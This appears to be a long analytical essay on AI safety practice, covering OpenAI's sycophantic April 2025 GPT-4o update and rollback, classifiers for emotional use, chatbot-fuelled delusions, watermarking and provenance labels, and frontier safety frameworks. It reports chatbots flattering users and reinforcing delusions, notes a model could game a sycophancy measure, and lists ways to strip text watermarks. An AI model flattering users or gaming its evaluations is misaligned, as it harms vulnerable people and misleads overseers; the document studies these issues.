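### Tests that existed by 2023

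A researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and by 2022 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had a test for them. Both dates come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Anthropic described the test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each question began with a short biography of an invented user, such as someone with strong political views, and the researchers counted how often the model gave the answer this user would prefer.

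In 2023, Anthropic found sycophancy in five leading assistants from different companies (The AI Downside, *Why AI Agrees With You*, 2026). Moresapien's *AI Sycophancy* describes another experiment, in which a model called the same argument strong when the user had signalled approval and weak when the user had signalled dislike.

These tests don't all measure the same thing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Every base model, meaning one not yet trained to act as an assistant, already deferred to claims in the prompt. But base models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training did. A developer who tests for only one of these behaviours could easily miss the other, and neither is quite the same as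 the unearned praise that ChatGPT's users noticed first.

### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the company had made five major updates to it in the previous year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

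In part of this training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

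The new model then went through several kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update | Influence on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Counted in favour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates | A failure could block the launch |
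| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it slightly off | Decision-makers considered it and overruled it |
| Trials with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it | Decisive in favour |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the process | None | None |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidate models and narrowed them to a handful. Four employees said that users in the trials preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

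The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, the decision-makers knew that some testers were uneasy, and they launched because the trial users had liked the model. On the day OpenAI's account came out, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers (Willison, 2025).

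OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

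The previous version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI called it more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

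OpenAI said that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have done harm. For example, a new reward signal and a new memory feature might each improve a model by 2 when added alone but make it worse by 3 when added together. The memory feature would then be worth +2 without the new signal and −5 with it, which would make the two strong substitutes.

In a complementarity trap, a company tests changes one at a time and rejects some that would have worked together. Here the same method leads it to accept changes that do harm together. A company can't test every combination, since ten changes can combine in more than a thousand ways, but it only has to test the one it plans to release.

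OpenAI did test that combination, but the tests missed the problem because none of those that counted towards the launch measured sycophancy. More testing of combinations would have achieved little without a new measure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If so, the explanation may be simpler: one change did most of the damage, and it looked beneficial alone because nobody was measuring flattery then either. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

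The user trials had a related weakness. In a post that Fortune quoted, the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that a flattering answer probably wins when people compare two answers side by side, but that people hate constant flattery. If so, adding up preferences for single answers may not show which model people prefer overall. But this can't be the whole explanation, because trial users were also more likely to return to HH each day. Many people may have liked being flattered, in which case no measure of how much users like a model would have revealed the fault.

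### Classifiers that OpenAI built and published

OpenAI admitted on May 2 that its ongoing research on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a chatbot imitates a user, hadn't yet become part of its process for releasing models. It had already published some research of this kind in March 2025, when it and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers, which label text automatically, for studying how people use ChatGPT emotionally.

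Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe the first set of 25 classifiers in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each classifier was a written question that a language model answered about a conversation, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first checked for themes such as loneliness or dependence. If one detected its theme, the system applied the narrower classifiers linked to it. The researchers ran the set on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They also built a second, expanded set and published the instructions for both online.

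The classifiers were research tools, and Phang and colleagues acknowledged that they had checked each one against only a small set of examples. They presented the results as descriptive statistics, not precise judgments of individual exchanges. Long conversations also caused false alarms, because the system could label a whole conversation based on one message. For example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of messages, with independent errors, would wrongly flag about 87% of conversations with 200 messages.

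Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, later tried some of the classifiers on the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. Over about 300 hours, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technology was in danger. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he stopped believing this with the help of Google's chatbot, Gemini.

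In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, a TechCrunch article, reports these figures from Adler's analysis. Because they are shares of messages, they don't rise simply because a conversation is long, as the chance of flagging the whole conversation would. But they depend on how accurately each message was labeled, and Adler chose the conversation because he already knew it had gone badly.

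Logs from other users make the figures more believable. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. But they used different definitions, and the sycophantic behaviour they found most often was reflecting the user's words back in a summary, which probably happens in many ordinary conversations too.

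### What OpenAI did with the classifiers

Adler argued that anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own tools could have seen the signs. It is unclear whether anyone was using them to monitor ordinary conversations. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had called the MIT project a first step and hadn't committed to using the classifiers in practice. Landymore wrote in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI hadn't said it was using them. Adler went further, telling Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". He had left the company before the classifiers came out, so he may not have known everything it did with them.

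OpenAI's reply to Nolan didn't settle the question. A spokesperson said Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company, with help from mental health experts, had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Their reporting makes it unlikely that the classifiers were part of routine monitoring in early 2025, but it doesn't rule out smaller internal uses.

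Using the classifiers as an alarm would have been harder than Adler's result suggests. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other users. It would correctly flag about 504,000 people and wrongly flag about 8 million. Someone would then have to decide what to do about each person flagged, though only about 6% of them would show such signs.

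The same classifier could be much less accurate and still be useful as a release test, because staff would only have to compare how often it flagged the new and old models on similar conversations. If it made the same errors on both, a large rise in unwavering agreement would still show up. OpenAI could have made this comparison in April with tools it had published in March, although nobody outside the company knows whether the classifiers would have separated HH from GG.

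The MIT study also gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI dropped the idea, then adopted it months later after reports of severe harm to some users.

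The factory trial in Sialkot is a reason to ask whether such objections reflect the objector's own interests, but these doubts may have been sincere. About 1,000 people took part in the study's 28-day experiment, and the worrying finding about heavy use was a correlation, so people who were already lonely or dependent may have used ChatGPT more. Still, a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needed less evidence than a major change to the product would.

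### What changed after the rollback

On May 2 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this even if it had only rough measurements or testers' impressions to go on, and even if user trials looked good. On paper this was a big change, because tests for problems such as hallucination and deception had until then mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches.

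In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian technology article, reports the company's own measurements. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's caution that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. But a separate comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

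OpenAI seems to have used a measure of sycophancy in training as well. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that describes both the rollback and a training reward aimed at sycophancy. A measure can do more good in training than in a final review, because developers can use it to change the model, not only to decide whether to release it. But the model may learn to score well on that measure while remaining sycophantic, so the final review needs a different one.

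It is harder to establish whether a bad sycophancy score could stop an OpenAI release in late 2026. OpenAI said it would let such results block a launch, and it measured sycophancy in GPT-5, but GPT-5 did well, so its release didn't test the promise. In October 2025 OpenAI described a five-step process for reducing harm to users in distress, from defining a problem to measuring it, reducing it and measuring again. Such a process can steadily improve a model without giving anyone the power to delay its release. Georgetown Law (2025) thought the announcement left parents, policymakers and mental health professionals with more questions.

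Outside evidence from 2026 is mixed. In March, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages that suggested psychosis. Researchers who posed as a delusional user found that newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude did better than Grok and Gemini, according to 404 Media. Anthropic used its own classifier on conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them. In a passage Willison quotes, the company put the rate at 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. A company that based release decisions on the average alone would miss these differences.

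### Research, anger and lawsuits

Complaints began as soon as HH came out, and two days later OpenAI gave in to public anger and decided to withdraw it. After three years of published research on sycophancy, the company's release process still had no test for it, and a weekend of ridicule made one urgent. But the research gave OpenAI something to build on. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was already working on sycophancy evaluations in April, and its main conclusion from the episode was that it had to speed this work up.

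The lawsuits came too late to explain OpenAI's first changes. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025, a few weeks after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful death suits. It had also begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm and introduced alerts for parents. The lawsuits may well have hastened these later steps, though OpenAI had been working on safety for vulnerable users since at least June. Lawsuits have continued. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes a July 2026 suit by a man who says ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania.

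But some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025 Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI had managed to reduce the serious mental health problems, and by the end of November customers could choose a friendlier personality. Also in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A sycophancy test that blocks releases is most valuable under this kind of pressure, which is also when managers are most tempted to waive it.

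### Whether the tests were too weak

OpenAI also said it missed the problem because its evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy. If so, the shortage was partly in research, and pressing the company to adopt the tests of 2022 and 2023 might have achieved little. Adler raised this possibility soon after the rollback in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, writing that OpenAI should have had tests but asking what they would have shown.

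The published tests give some reason for doubt. A model that doesn't copy a user's politics may still praise a terrible business plan, and a test with short questions can't show what happens over weeks of conversation. Long conversations remained a weakness even after OpenAI improved its tests. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges.

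But the fault in HH was easy to notice. Staff sensed it before the launch and users saw it within hours, so a few dozen questions about bad business plans would probably have revealed it. By August OpenAI had a test that could distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-5. Building that test must have been easier once everyone knew what to look for, but three months is not long, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April.

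If the rule that OpenAI announced in May had been in force in April, the testers' unease might have been enough to hold back HH without any new test. A new test without the rule would have been less certain to work, because its result would have gone to the same people who overruled the testers. They would have found a bad score harder to dismiss than a feeling, but they also had good scores from the user trials. Adoption was therefore an ordinary bottleneck for this release. OpenAI already had people to review each model and could block a release over tests for other dangers, so the missing rule was worth adding even without further sycophancy research.

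Without a better test, the rule would have delayed more good updates. If testers feel uneasy about 4 of every 20 updates and only one of the four is harmful, a company that acts every time delays three good updates to stop one bad one. Its managers will soon look for exceptions. A test that could pick out the harmful update would make the rule much easier to keep. Research and adoption would therefore have reinforced each other at OpenAI, though each had some value alone.

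A release rule would not have been enough to help Brooks, and even a perfect classifier would have helped him only if OpenAI had acted when it flagged his conversation. Adler suggested properly staffed support teams and gentle prompts to end a long chat and start a new one. But Brooks had already told OpenAI's support staff in writing that ChatGPT had severely affected him psychologically. Their replies included advice on how to change the name it called him, so flagging his case to the same team might not have helped either.

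## Labels for AI-made media that viewers may never see

OpenAI could have used a flattery test without anyone else's help. Labelling AI-made pictures, video and text, by contrast, usually takes several companies, because the company whose model makes an item seldom controls where people see it. Most popular image and video generators now mark what they make, but much of it still reaches viewers without a label.

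### How the marks work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed hiding a signal in these picks. Before each pick, their method uses a secret key to select a random set of "green" tokens and slightly raises their scores. The text still reads normally, but it has more green tokens than chance would produce. Someone with the key can work out which tokens were green at each step and count them.

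Suppose half of all tokens are green at each step and the watermark raises their share of the text to 65%. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens would have about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so the 130 in a marked passage stand out. A marked passage of 20 tokens would have about 13, but an unmarked passage of the same length would have at least 13 by chance about one time in eight. Short texts are therefore hard to judge. So is computer code, because the model often has only one sensible choice for the next token.

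*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes a different method, used by Google's SynthID-Text. The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities, the key assigns each a number, and the candidates go through a knockout tournament in which the higher number tends to win. A detector with the key recalculates the numbers and checks whether their average is unusually high. An image watermark is a pattern in the pixels that software can detect but people can't see.

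The other main technique attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the tool that makes or edits an image writes statements about its origin, the edits and any use of AI. It ties the statements to the file cryptographically and signs them with a certificate. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether anyone has tampered with it. Some cameras also add these records, starting with a Leica in October 2023, so they can help authenticate real photographs too. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't show that what an image depicts is true.

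A signed record can hold much more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose because screenshots and most uploads remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for putting both in its images, and says that they reinforce each other. For surviving uploads, though, they are partly substitutes. If the record survives half of all uploads and the watermark independently survives 80%, then 90% of images keep at least one. The watermark adds 80 percentage points by itself but only 40 when the image also has a record.

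### Four links

A label helps a viewer only if the generator marks the item, any editing tools preserve the mark, the platform reads it and displays a label, and the viewer notices and understands the label. Suppose each of these four links holds half the time, independently of the others. The share of items that arrive with a useful label is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6%. If generators started marking everything, the share would only double, to 12.5%. Raising all four links from 50% to 60% would do slightly better, at 13%.

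This is the function R × A again, with four factors instead of two. None is zero, so improving any one of them has some value by itself. If one link is much weaker than the rest, it deserves most of the effort. With three links at 90% and one at 10%, about 7% of items arrive with a useful label, and raising the weak link to 90% increases this to 66%.

In practice, failures at different links are correlated. If the same half of all items failed at every link, the other half would reach viewers with useful labels. But people who want to deceive have a reason to remove marks, so the items that lose their marks are probably the ones viewers most need labeled.

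### The text watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's text watermark failed at the start of this chain because the company built it but didn't use it. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in August 2024, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. Willison (2024), discussing the article, noted that OpenAI had had working prototypes for a couple of years.

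A survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But the Journal also reported a survey of ChatGPT users from the same month, in which nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. An August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) called the method highly accurate and said it held up when someone paraphrased parts of a text. However, a user could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that detection could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. It had put images, video and audio first because it considered them riskier.

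More research could help with some of these reasons more than others. A sturdier watermark would be harder to evade, but it could make the stigma worse, because it would expose more of the people who use ChatGPT to polish their English. It also wouldn't stop users from switching to a rival. Those who said they would use ChatGPT less were imagining a rival without a watermark, so a rule that covered every company would have removed much of the risk. But the risk didn't deter every company, since Google put SynthID-Text in Gemini in 2024, before any such rule applied.

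OpenAI changed course on October 5, 2026, when *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced text watermarking in response to the EU's AI Act, while warning that the technology still had "significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the new watermark, textGrain, would reach eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models could turn it on anywhere, but it would be off by default. It is unclear whether textGrain is a version of the watermark that OpenAI had held back.

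When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but it did much worse on mathematics. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*, a Korean news article, detection of 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when someone replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter. Most teachers couldn't check students' work for the watermark, because OpenAI is giving the detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it approves.

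### What platforms do with marked images and videos

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, that say they detect AI-made items by looking for embedded marks. Only a year earlier, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) noted that most platforms still left labelling to their users.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how well four platforms label AI-made media. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried standard machine-readable marks. On September 21, 2026, they uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which accepted only the videos. A day later, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had a label.

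The table also gives results from a smaller set of tools that the publication Indicator tested earlier in 2026. The last column comes from a separate collection of about 10,700 public posts and gives the share of AI labels that people could see without opening a post's description.

| Platform | Uploads labelled, September 2026 | Uploads labelled, Indicator's test | Labels visible on the post itself |
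|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not tested | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | About half | 82% |

Instagram seems to have improved a lot, although the two tests used different files. Some of the remaining failures are hard to excuse. TikTok says it reads C2PA records, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, even though OpenAI's tools attach these records. X labelled nothing from Meta AI or CapCut, which belongs to TikTok's owner, and YouTube missed a video from X's model, Grok.

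Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts and checked them again. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to posts it had labelled. Someone who saves a labelled video from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere may therefore pass on a file without the metadata that the next platform would look for.

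The upload test is a favourable case because nobody edited the files or tried to hide their origin. For a more realistic test, the researchers examined 500 of the public posts by hand. Among those returned by searches for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they found 43 deepfakes, realistic fakes that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers also counted only fakes they could recognise, and may have missed the most convincing ones.

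The 33% is well below the 61% in the upload test, perhaps because the deepfakes' makers removed the marks or used tools that don't add them. But it is higher than the share in some earlier audits. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI-made posts it identified on TikTok and fewer than a quarter on Instagram. Creators had added most of those labels themselves.

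A label in the description helps only people who open it. If Instagram showed 60% of its labels on the post itself in the upload test too, people scrolling past would have seen a label on only about half of the test files. The user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review suggest that labels generally help people recognise AI-made content, but that many people are confused about what the labels mean. Labels can also make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images, or put more trust in misleading AI images that have no label, so labelling a third of deepfakes might make the rest more convincing.

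### How companies kept their promise

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The companies met 53% of the criteria on average, but averaged 92% on provenance, or recording where content came from. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites provenance as the commitment that companies met best and the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) as the one they met worst.

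The 92% is partly an artefact of the scoring. The provenance commitment covered only audio and visual content, so companies that made no such models passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Of those eight, only Apple scored zero.

The criteria behind this high score cover whether a company marks its audio and images, offers a tool for recognising its own content, and works with others on technical standards. They don't cover whether platforms keep the marks or viewers see a label, so the score is compatible with the poor results on platforms. A company could meet every criterion and mark every image it made, but if the other three links each held half the time, only an eighth of its images would arrive with a useful label. The commitment didn't cover text, so OpenAI met all the criteria even though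 its text watermark went unused.

Companies may also have kept this promise best because it disrupted their business so little. Adding metadata to an image doesn't delay a release, and few users notice it. Displaying labels can do more harm to a platform's business, since some studies have found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI-made. Like the cutters in Sialkot, a platform may have reason not to welcome a tool that works. Meta received full marks for provenance as an AI developer, but in 2026 its platform Instagram was putting 40% of AI labels in the description.

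### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output since August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market had until December 2 to start doing so. The duty covers audio, images, video and text, and software must be able to detect the marks, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. By the time the duty took effect, about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

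People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must also visibly disclose that it is AI-made. An invisible mark from the provider doesn't satisfy that duty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's guide *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*. But the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could include a large share of those who post deepfakes on social media.

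The AI Act's marking duty doesn't apply to a platform that only hosts other people's posts. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to reduce those risks, but doesn't make them compulsory. EU law therefore puts much more pressure on generators, most of which were already marking images, than on platforms.

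California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU's marking duty. It requires large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate and to offer users the option of a visible disclosure. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, added duties for large online platforms starting January 1, 2027. Platforms must look for standard provenance data, tell users when it shows that AI made or substantially altered an item, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly strip the data if they can feasibly keep it. If California enforces these duties, they would address many of the failures in the September upload test, but not the removal of marks before an upload.

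### Whether the early research paid off

Companies used the early research when the law created demand for it. Google had published SynthID-Text in 2024, along with a test on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Anthropic based its watermark on that method and announced it within days of the EU deadline. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark covers text from supported models worldwide, including several released before the deadline. OpenAI had years of its own research to draw on, even if textGrain turns out to be a new design.

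It is harder to say how much companies gained from starting before the law existed. The AI Act became law in 2024, two years before the marking duty took effect, so a company could have waited for the law and still had time to finish, as in the earlier example of a test that takes two years to build. But the research may have made the law more likely, and so helped create demand for work that had seemed worthless because no company wanted it. The Act's preamble names watermarks and metadata as ways to comply, and legislators would have found it harder to require marks if nobody had shown how to make them.

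There is less evidence that readers have benefited. Anthropic offers everyone a free tool for checking files' credentials, but it limits text detection to some businesses and groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Nemecek and colleagues argue that such limits prevent outsiders from testing companies' claims about their watermarks, so they tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models instead. The watermark did not measurably affect prose quality. On code, one model's answers were correct slightly less often, and detection was little better than chance.

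Some of what OpenAI had worried about also happened to Anthropic. The business press reported that users had cancelled subscriptions in protest. Within a week, more than 10,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub had endorsed a tool that claimed to remove the watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. OpenAI still leaves its text watermark off by default outside the EU, so its users there have one less reason to leave.

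For images and video, effort is now scarce on the platforms' side. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms check for standard marks more consistently, keep them after an upload and show every label on the post itself. At least one platform already does each of these to some extent, so they need little new research. Most files from popular tools carry marks, so each step would help by itself, which makes this an ordinary bottleneck instead of a complementarity trap. If labels reduce engagement, however, persuading platforms may achieve less than California's law.

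When the maker of a deepfake has removed its marks, a platform can't catch it by getting better at reading marks. The platform needs a detector that works from the image or video alone, and such detectors sometimes flag genuine footage. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove the labels it applies. This protects people whose real videos were flagged by mistake, but it also lets someone who posts a deepfake remove its label.

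## Safety frameworks and tests that need not change a decision

Labelling AI-made media requires several companies to act, but a single company both tests its own model for dangerous abilities and decides whether to release it. It can tie the decision to the test in advance by publishing a frontier safety framework. The framework lists the dangers the company will test its strongest models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It then sets thresholds and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one.

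Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for a model that could help someone create biological weapons. The company can still release a model that crosses a threshold once the safeguards are ready. The test therefore blocks a release only if the company can't build adequate safeguards and keeps its promise to wait.

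At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published nothing at the time of the list. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Neither had a framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies.

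### Scoring the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared all twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, such as whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it ignores, 10% for a bare mention and 50% for a moderately detailed commitment. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it.

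Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. (G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write its framework.) The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best practice combined | Gap in percentage points |
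|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, who can object, who audits | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification | Finding and describing dangers | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation | Measuring risk and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that these gaps reflect two different problems. Governance may have an adoption problem, because good practices exist but most AI companies don't use them. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and some AI companies have written similar arrangements into their frameworks. Risk analysis may have an innovation problem, because nobody yet has a good way to measure some of AI's dangers.

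The other two dimensions fall in between, and results within treatment vary. Best practice reaches 74% for protecting models from theft, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but only 40% for preventing misuse of a released model. Safeguards against losing control of a model are the weakest, with a median of 6%.

### What the scores can't separate

If this reading is right, a funder should pay for adoption effort in governance and for research in risk analysis. But the scores measure only what companies currently promise, so the highest score can also be low because a company has dropped a good practice. For example, none of the twelve companies scores above 10% on committing to look for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. This need not mean that innovation is lacking, since OpenAI's first framework included a team for this work and researchers have published methods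 for such searches. Similarly, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included a number, twice the rate of progress in 2020–2024. The next version used only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which lowered the company's score for risk analysis even though researchers still knew how to set a numerical threshold.

The best score on a criterion can also mislead. On 16 of the 65 criteria, it came from outside the five companies with the most capable models. G42 scored 90% for both its risk committee and its promise of yearly outside audits. These may be good arrangements, but a company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can promise a lot without giving up much. It is harder to know whether the same committee would delay a profitable release at a leading developer.

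Averaging the dimensions also treats each as useful on its own. A company with perfect governance and nothing else would score 25%, but its risk committee would have no results to consider, like the release committee without a flattery test. Until risk analysis also improves, better governance is probably worth less than the 55-point gap suggests.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's framework may not match what it does. A careful company may write down less than a careless one. The only way to tell whether the two match is to look at what companies did when a test or promise became inconvenient.

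### Promises that companies changed or left unmet

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to share such results. xAI's draft framework from February had included specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests. The final version, in August, removed those thresholds. It also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards with a statement that the company "may" give outside testers its documents. The study found no clear justification for these changes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later concluded that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

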